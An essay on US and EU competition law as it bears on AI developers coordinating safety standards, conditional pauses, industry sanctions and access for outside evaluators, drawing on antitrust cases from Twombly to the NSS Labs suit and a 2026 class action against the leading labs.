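The most recent of the four, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), set out what a complaint must contain for a case to proceed. Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. As evidence, they said that none had entered another's territory, and they quoted the head of one company as saying that doing so might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court ruled that the case should be dismissed. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and these former monopolists might each have preferred to stay in their own territories. The justices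 were also concerned that the expense of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its documents, can push even innocent defendants to settle.

*Twombly* therefore applies at the start of a lawsuit, when the plaintiffs need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible. *Monsanto* applies after discovery, when they need evidence that tends to rule out independent action. An AI company could spend years in litigation before winning easily at the later stage.

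### Plus factors and trade associations

Plus factors are facts beyond similar conduct that let a court infer that rivals agreed. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015) is especially important for AI companies because that court's rulings bind federal judges in California, where several AI companies are based. Guitar buyers sued Guitar Center, the largest American retailer of instruments, along with Fender, Gibson, Yamaha and other manufacturers. Each manufacturer had adopted a policy setting a minimum price at which shops could advertise its guitars. The buyers alleged that Guitar Center had pressed the manufacturers to adopt these policies and that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves to do so.

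The manufacturers had met at events held by their trade association, the National Association of Music Merchants. The FTC had already investigated the association and, according to the National Law Review's *Guitar Center*, alleged that it had "permitted and encouraged" competing retailers to discuss minimum prices at its meetings. The association settled in 2009 without admitting fault. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the dismissal of the buyers' case. It considered six "plus factors" and, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Action*, found that the facts could just as easily reflect rational and legal business behaviour.

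The table sets out the six factors and applies each to four developers that adopt the same AI testing standard.

| Plus factor | In the guitar case | For developers that adopt the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| A common motive to conspire | Almost any firm in a concentrated market has one, so it adds little | All four would like to stop rivals saving money by skipping tests, which also adds little |
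| Conduct against the firm's own interest | Each manufacturer had reason to please its largest customer | Tests can win customers and reduce legal risk even if rivals skip them |
| Similar policies at the same time | The manufacturers adopted theirs over several years | A published standard explains similar tests, but it may not explain identical start dates |
| A government investigation | The FTC's settlement was with the association | An inquiry may prompt lawsuits but does not prove a deal |
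| Trade-association meetings | Attending meetings is not agreeing | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum would not be enough |
| Suspicious market results | Guitar prices rose while sales fell, but there were innocent explanations | Fewer or slower releases might come from a shortage of computing power |

Conduct against self-interest probably carries the most weight. A developer has plenty of reasons to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge even if nobody else does, because a hospital may ask for the results and a jury may later ask why the company did not look. It has much less reason to stop training new models for six months while its competitors continue. The Ninth Circuit observed that an agreement is easier to infer when acting alone would be so risky that no reasonable firm would try it without advance assurance. If four developers paused in the same week, a plaintiff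 would quote that passage. The developers might answer that they had all reacted to the same frightening incident, which could well be true. Their defense would be stronger if the pauses differed in length and scope and each company's records showed why it chose its own.

In a dissent from the guitar ruling quoted by Courthouse News, Judge Harry Pregerson wrote that the factors, "truly analyzed together", strongly suggested an illegal agreement. He found the rise in prices despite falling demand the most suggestive. The disagreement was largely about whether to weigh the factors together or separately. Six facts that each have an innocent explanation may still be unlikely to occur together by chance, so a judge who weighs them together will let more cases proceed than one who dismisses them one by one.

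Industry bodies therefore give their members only limited protection. The developers can send engineers to the Frontier Model Forum to hear a talk on a new test, then decide separately whether to use it. The antitrust risk increases if each company says at the end of the meeting when it will start using the test, or if someone calls the absent companies afterwards.

### Promises that depend on rivals

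A developer that is afraid of falling behind often prefers to make a conditional commitment, a public statement that it will take a step if its rivals do too. This makes economic sense but is awkward under antitrust law. By setting the condition, the developer in effect admits that the step would not be profitable unless rivals joined in, and conduct of that kind persuaded the Supreme Court in the Texas cinema case that the companies had agreed to act together.

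Conditional promises can become an agreement without any direct contact between the firms. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us wanted toy manufacturers to stop selling their popular lines to warehouse clubs. Several manufacturers were willing only if their competitors did the same, so Toys "R" Us carried assurances from one to the next. The FTC found that the manufacturers had agreed with one another, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2000. An AI evaluator could play a similar role if it told each of four developers in confidence that the other three would delay their next release provided everyone did. If all four then delayed, the fact that they had never met would be a weak defense.

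A conditional statement made in public is easier to defend. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told stock analysts that the airline had the software ready to charge for a first checked bag, but had held back mainly because Delta, its biggest competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued in 2009. The judge allowed the case to proceed but ruled for the airlines after years of discovery, and an appeals court affirmed in 2018. Delta's internal records showed that it had its own reasons for the fee, including its merger with Northwest, which already charged one. The airlines won because of those records, so a developer that follows a rival's offer would want equally good ones.

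Anthropic's statement about pausing if its rivals verifiably do so resembles AirTran's remark. It doesn't specify how long a pause would last or what would end it, and nobody has to respond to it. If OpenAI and Google each published a matching statement with the same trigger and the same method of verification, the three documents would look much like an exchange of promises. Each company could truthfully say that it had only published a policy, but a court would care more about whether each had received the assurance it was waiting for.

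Safety frameworks contain a different kind of condition, which loosens a company's rules when a rival behaves badly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger someone else had already created. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated the steps it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

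A company that relaxes its own rules after a rival's release is competing harder, and antitrust law rarely objects to that. Such clauses therefore bear only a weak resemblance to a cartel's threat to cut prices if any member does. They would look worse if several companies had negotiated the wording together. Anthropic's separation of the two lists is useful legally as well as practically, because the steps it will take regardless of what other companies do are the easiest to defend as independent.

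A firm that proposes an agreement may face legal trouble even if nobody accepts. Section 1 does not cover a rejected offer, but the FTC treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act. Valassis, one of two big producers of coupon inserts for American newspapers, laid out terms for ending a price war on a July 2004 call with investors. It would stop pursuing its rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. Otherwise, it would go back to cutting prices. The FTC alleged that Valassis had no legitimate reason to give investors that much detail, and the two settled in 2006. The FTC did not allege that the rival had agreed. In 2010 it settled with U-Haul, whose chairman had said on an investor call that the company would hold its higher truck-rental rates for a while and wait for Budget to match them.

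These settlements have limited reach. They concerned prices and customers, and because the companies settled, judges have had little opportunity to test the theory. The usual result is an order not to repeat the conduct, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC's statute. A call for every developer to run a safety test also has an obvious audience besides competitors, including legislators and customers, and the FTC would face a serious free-speech objection if it tried to punish such a call. A developer takes a greater legal risk if it names its competitors and proposes how many months each should wait between releases.

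### The saw makers and the finger-saving brake

Rival power-tool makers allegedly agreed to keep a safety technology off the market. In the 1990s Stephen Gass invented a device that detects when a person touches a table saw's blade, then stops and retracts it, so that the user suffers a nick instead of losing a finger. His company, SawStop, demonstrated a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and offered licences to the big manufacturers for about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. The Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015) recounts what SawStop alleged happened next.

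Several manufacturers were impressed, but if one sold saws with the brake, a customer injured by another's saw could argue in court that a safer design had been available. According to SawStop, manufacturers met in October 2001 during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, and decided that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would, then decided not to adopt it. By January 2002, Ryobi had agreed to a licence starting at 3%, but it stopped replying after SawStop asked it to correct a small ambiguity. Emerson ended its negotiations for reasons that SawStop called pretexts. Black & Decker offered 1% and wanted SawStop to take on various liabilities.

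In December 2002 Gass asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private safety-standards organization, to require the brake on every table saw. The responsible panel rejected the proposal, and SawStop alleged that the manufacturers controlled the panel and had voted as a bloc. It also accused them of promoting weaker blade-guard standards to keep its device out. SawStop began making its own saws in 2004 and sued in February 2014.

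In *SD3, LLC et al v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc* (2014), the trial judge in the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed the whole case. The judge reasoned that companies boycotting SawStop were unlikely to have kept negotiating with it for months, and that Ryobi had signed a licence. Manufacturers might also have had their own doubts about an expensive device with no record in the market. On the standards panel, the judge held that taking part in a standards body or belonging to a trade association is not enough to show a conspiracy.

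The Fourth Circuit agreed with the trial judge about the standards but revived the boycott claim by two votes to one. Besides repeated refusals, SawStop had alleged a particular meeting, the companies present, a vote, a shared worry about liability and stalling afterwards, according to *SD3 LLC v. Black & Decker* on the case-summary site Midpage. The majority thought the trial judge had demanded too much too early, because a complaint can go forward even if the judge doubts that the plaintiffs will ever prove it. Judge Wilkinson dissented on the boycott claim, and the National Law Review describes the judges' exchange as a series of pithy attacks. The manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but it declined in June 2016, according to WLF's *Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. v. SD3, LLC and SawStop LLC* (2016). WLF, a legal foundation sympathetic to business, had filed a brief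 supporting the manufacturers.

SawStop eventually lost because the trial judge ruled that it had missed the four-year deadline, having sued about twelve years after the alleged meeting. The Fourth Circuit affirmed in 2018 in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*, because SawStop had not investigated its suspicions diligently enough to extend the deadline. No court decided whether the manufacturers had made the pact.

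A similar dispute could arise in AI if a start-up offered four developers a monitor that catches models lying to their users, at a price none of them liked. Each could refuse it. But if their lawyers met at an industry event and shared their worry that one developer's adoption would make the others look negligent, a later run of refusals would give the start-up a plausible complaint. The 2015 ruling also gives some reassurance to people who write standards, because the Fourth Circuit would not infer a conspiracy merely because industry members had voted down a proposal that would have cost them money.

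### *Buist v. Anthropic*

*Buist* tests these rules directly on AI companies. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, among other steps. AP reported that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly expressed agreement the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks to "prioritize safety" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Lehane did not expect to need a waiver.

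Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September in the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

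The complaint described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements. It has no leaked emails or cooperating witness, which conspiracy cases normally depend on. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This supports the argument that no lab would slow down without assurances from the others.

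The plaintiffs' most inventive argument is that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. But a request for permission is at least as consistent with not having acted yet. Amodei's essay describes coordination that is "legally challenging" and will require government support, which would be an unusual way to describe an agreement already made. If courts routinely treated such requests as admissions, companies would have a reason to stop asking. Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but he said OpenAI would not wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean audits and shared tests rather than a slower pace.

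*Interstate Circuit* is probably the plaintiffs' best precedent, since Amodei publicly invited rivals to act together and they responded warmly. But the film distributors in that case changed their supply terms after receiving the letter from Texas, whereas the plaintiffs in *Buist* sued six days after the essay appeared, before the companies had much time to change anything. It is also hard to say what the companies had agreed to do. Amodei did not specify how much slower they should go or for how long, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". An executive can share a worry, or even endorse a plan, without promising to act on it. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court approved of reading an executive's quoted remarks in their full context, so a judge may read the whole essay and not only the lines quoted in the complaint.

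The case against SpaceXAI is even weaker. The joint work Lehane described involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while Musk's part, according to AP, was a public reply. The Fourth Circuit dismissed several companies from the saw case because SawStop had not alleged what each had done, and Musk's lawyers could make the same argument.

Proving injury may be an even bigger problem. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. To collect damages, they have to show that they lost money by comparing the chatbots they got with the better ones they would have had without the agreement. Nobody can reliably measure that difference a week after an essay, and it would be difficult even after a year, because model quality depends on chips, data and luck as well as effort. The injunction is more realistic, since a court can forbid a threatened violation before it has cost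 anyone money.

Even a weak complaint can put the companies at risk if it gets past a motion to dismiss, because the plaintiffs could then ask for the messages from the weeks of work that Lehane described. The companies will have a much better defence if those messages are about how to test models for dangerous capabilities than if they are about who will delay which release.

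## Which sanctions turn a standard into a restraint

A plaintiff who proves an agreement must still show that it restrains trade unreasonably. For a safety standard, that depends largely on what happens to a company that ignores the standard. The best-known authority is a footnote in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), where the U.S. Supreme Court noted that most lower courts apply the rule of reason when private associations set product standards. The Court added that joint efforts "to enforce (rather than just agree upon)" such standards face stricter scrutiny.

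The case arose from a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members that publishes the National Electrical Code. The Code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, wanted that approved too. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no at its annual meeting, where group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost 394 to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling, for profits it lost because the Code left out its product. The Supreme Court let the award stand and refused to treat packing the meeting as lobbying.

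The association could not punish a builder who used plastic. But private laboratories normally would not list a product that fell outside the Code, and many insurers would not cover a building that did not conform to it. A standard can therefore do real damage without a formal penalty if enough others rely on it.

The footnote is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The justices expressly declined to review whether the steel producers had violated the Sherman Act, so the outcome did not depend on the difference between agreeing on a standard and enforcing it. They also did not explain how much more rigorous the scrutiny of enforcement should be. They cited two older cases, *Radiant Burners* and *Fashion Originators' Guild*, in which an industry group cut off supplies to outsiders, and they may have had that kind of enforcement in mind more than a fine that members accept in advance.

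Still, the distinction makes sense, because a published standard leaves people free to disagree. A developer that thinks a test is useless can skip it and explain why, and a customer who finds the explanation convincing can buy the model anyway. If many customers do, the people who wrote the standard learn that they may have made a mistake. A sanction takes away some of that freedom, because the developer must comply or accept the penalty even if its customers agree that the test is useless. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since in the same opinion the Court described agreement on a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". But a firm can leave an implicit agreement much more easily when nobody will punish it for doing so.

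### Approval without a penalty

Three appeals courts considered standards without sanctions in 1988 and 1989, and the standard setters won each time.

The first case concerned sucker rods, the long steel rods that drive the pump at the bottom of an oil well. Consolidated Metal Products had found a cheaper way to make them, from three pieces of steel instead of one. In June 1981 it applied for the monogram of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and the only American body that set standards for oil-field equipment. The institute took almost two years to grant the monogram, and a week after it did, Consolidated sued, arguing that the delay was unjustified and had cost it sales.

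In *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), the Fifth Circuit ruled for the institute without a trial. Judge Wisdom wrote that an association that evaluates products commits no per se violation by withholding approval, whatever its reason, if it does not constrain anyone to follow its advice. Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of rod in 1981 without the institute's monogram, and it had no evidence that the institute pressed oil companies to buy only approved rods. The claim also failed under the rule of reason, because a mistaken or slow decision about one product does not prove harm to competition.

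Wisdom argued on economic grounds that the market corrects errors in a voluntary seal of approval. Buyers trust the monogram because the institute has judged equipment well. If it starts to judge badly, some of them will try unapproved rods, find that they work and rely less on the monogram. The manufacturer can also offer warranties and free samples, or pay someone else to test its product. Wisdom admitted that a bad evaluation could do harm in the short run, before enough buyers had shopped around.

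This argument applies only partly to AI safety. An oil company soon finds out if a rod breaks. A hospital that buys a model that failed a test for biological-weapons knowledge will probably never learn from its own use whether the test was right, because the danger is rare and would mostly fall on other people. A bad safety standard could therefore keep its influence much longer than a bad standard for rods. That is a reason to care who writes the standard, although it does not make the standard a restraint.

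In the second case, a trade association of cast-iron pipe makers published a specification for pipe couplings. Clamp-All made a sturdier coupling with a list price four to five times as high, and it accused the association's members of holding back its sales by means that included improper influence over certification. In *Clamp-All Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*, Breyer (1988), then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, found no violation. He explained that conduct is anticompetitive if it harms the competitive process, and that harm to one competitor is not enough. Clamp-All had also benefited from a standard. It had about 65% of the market in Massachusetts, where for several years only its coupling had met the state's performance standard, and the defendants complained that it had lobbied to keep their cheaper product out.

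In the third case, the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the profession's largest association, called radial keratotomy "experimental" in 1980 and urged caution until researchers knew more. The operation corrects nearsightedness with small cuts in the cornea. Eight eye surgeons who performed it sued, claiming that the label had reduced demand for their services. Judge Easterbrook (1989) began his opinion in *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology, Inc.* with "There can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The academy "did not expel or discipline or even scowl at members" who performed the operation, and it did not ask hospitals to forbid it or insurers to stop paying for it. One of the plaintiffs performed 1,181 operations in 1982 and 1,314 the next year.

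Easterbrook went further than the *Allied Tube* footnote and wrote that the enforcement mechanisms are themselves the restraints of trade, and that without them there is only uncoordinated individual action. On that reasoning, an industry body could publish a list of models that had failed its safety test, and customers' belief in the list would not by itself give a listed developer an antitrust claim. If the list was wrong, the developer's remedy would be to dispute it publicly.

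But Easterbrook was confident partly because thousands of ophthalmologists compete, so no single one can reduce the supply of eye surgery by refusing to operate. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and several of them also sell cloud computing or distribute other companies' models. If those companies took the list as a signal to stop dealing with the developer, a court might well treat the case differently.

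Lawrence Sullivan, an antitrust scholar, argued that even a purely advisory standard should be illegal per se if a plaintiff can show that it is unreasonable, because the risk of injury to competitors is otherwise too great. Judge Wisdom replied that this would turn federal courts into boards of review for every product-testing service, and that the threat of treble damages would discourage people from writing useful standards. His reply is persuasive for honest mistakes, but much less so if competitors have captured the process, as steel producers did in a case the Supreme Court decided one week after *Consolidated Metal*. In *Consolidated Metal*, by contrast, the institute's committee that doubted the three-piece rods consisted of companies that bought rods and had no reason to want a cheaper supplier to fail.

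A company may still argue against a rival's product inside a standards body. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed earlier in the *Allied Tube* litigation, states that presenting accurate technical information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful. An Anthropic engineer could therefore tell a standards committee that a competitor's monitoring system misses certain attacks, as long as the claim is accurate.

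### Audits, fines and expulsion

The mildest measure a standards body can add to its advice is an audit, which shows members who is complying. An audit does not restrict what companies do, but it can expose information they would otherwise keep from each other.

In *Clamp-All*, Breyer described an old, routine-looking freight practice that helped firms with high prices catch a rival that secretly offered discounts. Every seller charged freight as if it shipped from the same city, wherever its factory was, so none could hide a discount in the delivery charge. A safety audit could have a similar effect if the auditor told each developer when its rivals planned to release new models and how capable those models were. Most of that risk goes away if the auditor tells the other members only whether a developer passed.

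Expulsion is a heavier sanction, and it may amount to a group boycott, which is an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with someone or to induce others to refuse. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985). Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. Outsiders could buy from it at the same price as members, but members effectively paid less because they got a yearly rebate from its profits. In 1978 the cooperative expelled Pacific Stationery, a member for twenty years, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific thought it was expelled for keeping its own wholesale business. The cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

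Pacific argued that expulsion without a hearing was a boycott and so illegal per se. The Supreme Court disagreed. A buying cooperative can lower its members' costs, and it needs rules, and some way to enforce them, in order to work. Expelling a member is therefore not the kind of act that almost always harms competition. The Court would consider the per se rule only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that a firm needs in order to compete. Pacific could still buy pens and paper from Northwest or from anyone else. The missing hearing did not decide the matter either, because the antitrust laws do not require joint ventures to give their members due process. (The Court had seemed to suggest otherwise in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, but that case involved an exchange with regulatory duties under federal law.)

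The test gives AI companies some guidance on how to design a safety body. A member that skips the required safety tests and loses only its seat at meetings and the right to display a logo has lost little that it needs. It loses much more if membership brings access to a shared collection of dangerous test questions that no company could assemble alone, or if large customers buy only from members. An expelled developer could then argue that the group controls something essential, and could probably also show that the group has market power, at least if the founders include several of the leading developers. Showing both would not make the expulsion illegal, but the group would have to defend its reasons.

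*Northwest Wholesale* did not involve fines, which can restrain a developer more than expulsion does. An expelled developer is free to ignore the standard, while a fined developer remains in the group and has to change its conduct or keep paying. Much would depend on whether a member can resign before the fine falls due. If it can, it has agreed to the fine and can still escape it. If the contract binds members for ten years, or makes them pay a large sum to leave, the standard is hardly voluntary.

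A court would also ask what the fine protects. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity. A fine for leaking the shared test questions is an easy example, since the tests stop working once models have trained on the answers. So is a fine for claiming to have passed a test that the company never ran. A fine for releasing a model before an agreed date is much harder to call ancillary, because the delay is the main thing the parties agreed to.

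Who receives the fines also matters. If they go to the other members, each member has a financial reason to find violations, including doubtful ones, and to vote for rules that its rivals will find expensive. Paying the fines to an unconnected research charity would remove at least that incentive.

European competition law gives more weight to the obligation itself. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard-setting agreement will normally not restrict competition if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms, and the agreement contains no obligation to comply. The $50 million testing contract would fail the last condition. That alone would not make it illegal, but the developers would lose the safe harbor, and the Commission would have to examine the contract's effects on the market. Participants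 in sustainability standards have more leeway under the guidelines. They may bind themselves to comply and monitor one another if they put no pressure on companies that prefer to stay out and if they meet other conditions, including one about prices or market share. It is uncertain whether an AI safety standard would count as a sustainability standard.

### Pressure on customers and suppliers

The law is much less tolerant when a group punishes companies that never joined it. In the 1930s, American dress designers complained that cheaper manufacturers copied their work as soon as it reached the shops. The law gave dress designs little protection, so the designers and the makers of their fabrics formed the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell to any retailer that also stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them because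 they feared losing their supplies.

The Guild sent inspectors into stores to look for copies. If a retailer disputed the result, a tribunal decided whether the dress was a copy, and another heard appeals. The Guild "red-carded" retailers that would not cooperate. Members faced heavy fines for selling to those stores, and the Guild audited their books to check. Losing Guild suppliers was a serious threat because members made more than 60% of the country's higher-priced dresses.

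In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against the Guild. The justices called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for an industry and punished people for breaking them. The Court held that the FTC had been right to refuse the Guild's evidence that its methods were a reasonable defense against a real wrong. It added that the boycott would have been unlawful even if copying were illegal in every state.

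A safety authority with inspectors, an appeals panel, fines and a list of disfavored companies would closely resemble the Guild. Fair procedure does not necessarily make strong sanctions acceptable, although designers of such bodies often assume it does. The Guild had more procedure than most trade associations, but this did not help because its sanctions fell on retailers and, through them, on rival manufacturers that had never agreed to the rules. AI companies would have a better purpose than protecting dress designs, but the Guild's members also believed they were stopping something harmful, and the Court would not let them stop it by boycott.

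*Radiant Burners* (1961), the gas-burner case described earlier, applied the same rule to a product standard. Radiant had twice submitted its burner to the American Gas Association without getting approval, although it claimed that the burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed. The lower courts saw no evident harm to the public in one manufacturer's troubles, but the Supreme Court said that a boycott can be illegal even if it ruins only one small business. The Court had only Radiant's allegations to consider, so it did not decide whether the tests were biased or whether Radiant's claims about its burner were true.

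Wisdom distinguished that case from the sucker-rod case by whether customers could still use the product. The petroleum institute denied Consolidated a useful endorsement, but an oil company that bought the rods could still use them in a well. A family that bought a Radiant burner could get no gas for it, so the utility's refusal overrode the customer's judgment.

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI. A developer needs an enormous number of chips to train a frontier model and serve it to customers, and many developers rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies also build or sell AI models that compete with those of the developers renting from them. If the three agreed to rent no capacity to a start-up that had failed an industry safety test, the start-up would be in much the same position as Radiant. Each company could adopt such a policy independently with far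 less risk. Pressure on customers is a similar but weaker problem. Four developers that agree not to sell to a bank if it also uses an untested model are doing roughly what the Guild did to retailers.

### How far the boycott rule has shrunk

Courts no longer condemn such arrangements almost automatically, as a plaintiff in 1961 could expect. In *Northwest Wholesale*, the Supreme Court identified what the worst boycotts in its earlier cases had in common. In the Ninth Circuit's summary, the boycott cuts off something the victim needs to compete, the boycotters have a dominant position in the market, and they have no plausible argument that their conduct makes the market more efficient or competitive. A boycott can be illegal per se without having all of these traits, so judges have a good deal of discretion.

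The following year, in a case about dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers, the Court warned against classifying business arrangements as "boycotts" when their economic effect is not immediately obvious. The dentists still lost under the rule of reason. In 1998, in *NYNEX v. Discon*, the Court limited the per se rule for boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. The per se rule still applies to boycotts over money. In 1990 the Court condemned a group of Washington lawyers who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more.

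The Supreme Court has not overruled *Fashion Originators' Guild* or *Radiant Burners*. In *Northwest Wholesale* it cited the first as an example of boycotters with a dominant position and the second as an example of a firm that lost access to something it needed. An agreement by the largest cloud companies to cut off an untested developer could have both features. The companies would then depend on their justification to avoid the per se rule. The Ninth Circuit applies the rule of reason instead whenever defendants offer a plausible argument that their practice makes markets more competitive, and a common safety test that helps buyers compare models would probably qualify. The plaintiff could still win, but would have to prove harm under the rule of reason.

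### The dispute over malware testing

A 2018 lawsuit shows how a court in the AI companies' home district treated a modern version of the problem. NSS Labs tested security software that protects laptops and phones from attack, and sold reports comparing the products. NSS and other testing firms belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), but so did many of the software vendors, who outnumbered them.

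In May 2018, AMTSO adopted a testing standard that let testers choose their methods but required them to give vendors their test plans in advance. According to SearchSecurity, a technology news site, the stated purpose was to let vendors point out problems with a test's design. NSS thought the real purpose was to let vendors cheat. A vendor that knows which attacks are coming can prepare its product for those and leave it weak against others, and customers will then see a good score for a product that does not protect them. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO* reports that, according to the suit, three other testing firms had also opposed the standard.

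NSS sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET that September. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, NSS alleged that vendors met at a conference in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed to have AMTSO write a standard and to refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. NSS alleged that a Symantec employee emailed AMTSO's members on 19 May 2018 to say that Symantec would not deal with such testers, and that other vendors announced the same policy two days later at a meeting in Portland. It also alleged that vendors had agreed on license terms that barred customers from letting anyone use their copies for comparative tests.

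The defendants rejected all of this. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play" testing company that obtained products by fraud. CrowdStrike had sued NSS in February 2017 to stop it from publishing test results, according to CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. NSS later dropped CrowdStrike from its own case.

AMTSO tried to end the per se claims by invoking the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which requires courts to judge a qualifying body's standard-setting under the rule of reason. To qualify, the body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Justice Department, which was not a party, filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) arguing that AMTSO could not get this protection merely by asserting that it qualified. AMTSO had conceded that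 "vendors do numerically outnumber testers", and the other safeguards offer little protection if one group can outvote everyone else. The department wanted AMTSO to prove with evidence, later in the case, that its process was balanced.

AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe responded that this reading would gut the statute (*Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*). A small non-profit gains little from legal protection if it must go to trial to show that it qualifies. Baron and Larouche (2019), in *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, agree that only bodies with the right procedures should qualify, but think the department defined balance too narrowly and should have looked at the procedures as a whole. Balance is also hard to achieve by counting votes. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, describes one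 large American body that sets minimum numbers for each interest group on its formal committees, although smaller working groups drawn mostly from industry write much of the text.

On 13 August 2019, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the whole complaint, with permission to amend it, without resolving the argument about the statute. The standard was voluntary, AMTSO's members had passed it in what looked like a legitimate vote, and its foreword gave a plausible reason for better communication between testers and vendors. That was enough to rule out the per se claims as NSS had framed them. The complaint also did not allege that ESET attended the San Francisco meeting, and ESET had voted against the standard. Nor did it specify whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of the vendors NSS might work for. And NSS was still testing products without giving notice, so it was hard to see how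 adopting the standard had injured it.

NSS had argued that the vendors' agreement to boycott was separate from the standard and needed its own justification, but Freeman could not find that separation in the complaint. This is the least satisfying part of the ruling, because the *Allied Tube* footnote rests on that separation, yet the order cites *Allied Tube* only for the packed meeting. A foreword explaining why advance notice makes tests fairer does not explain why competing vendors should agree to shun a tester that gives none. Freeman left room for NSS to make the argument again with better facts.

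NSS never did so in court. It withdrew the suit on 3 December 2019 and kept the right to refile. NSS Labs (2019) explained that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced during the year and that vendors were working better with testers. A plaintiff that has just lost the first round has other reasons to withdraw, so the explanation is modest evidence that the lawsuit changed anything. Because NSS withdrew, no court decided whether the vendors had agreed to a boycott or whether such a boycott would have been legal.

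### What the case means for AI evaluators

AI developers also depend on outside evaluators and have similar reasons to want some control over them. Suppose four developers agree to admit only evaluators that follow a common protocol, which requires them to submit their test plans a month in advance. The notice would let a developer point out that a question is ambiguous or that the test needs a setting the model does not have. It would also give the developer a month to train the model on similar questions.

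An excluded AI evaluator would have a stronger case than NSS in some ways. NSS could test products already on the market, and it kept doing so without the vendors' cooperation. An evaluator that studies unreleased models, or needs to see more than the public version reveals, can't do that work until a developer gives it access. If all four developers refused, it would lose access to nearly everything it needs. It could also state the developers' combined market share in its complaint, which NSS failed to do.

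The per se rule would probably still not apply, because an evaluator does not compete with the developers, and the developers could offer plausible reasons for a protocol. A thief could steal unreleased weights from an evaluator with access to them, so a shared security rule seems easy to defend. A rule that evaluators may publish only what the developer approves would be much harder to defend, because it would deprive customers of the information the tests are supposed to produce.

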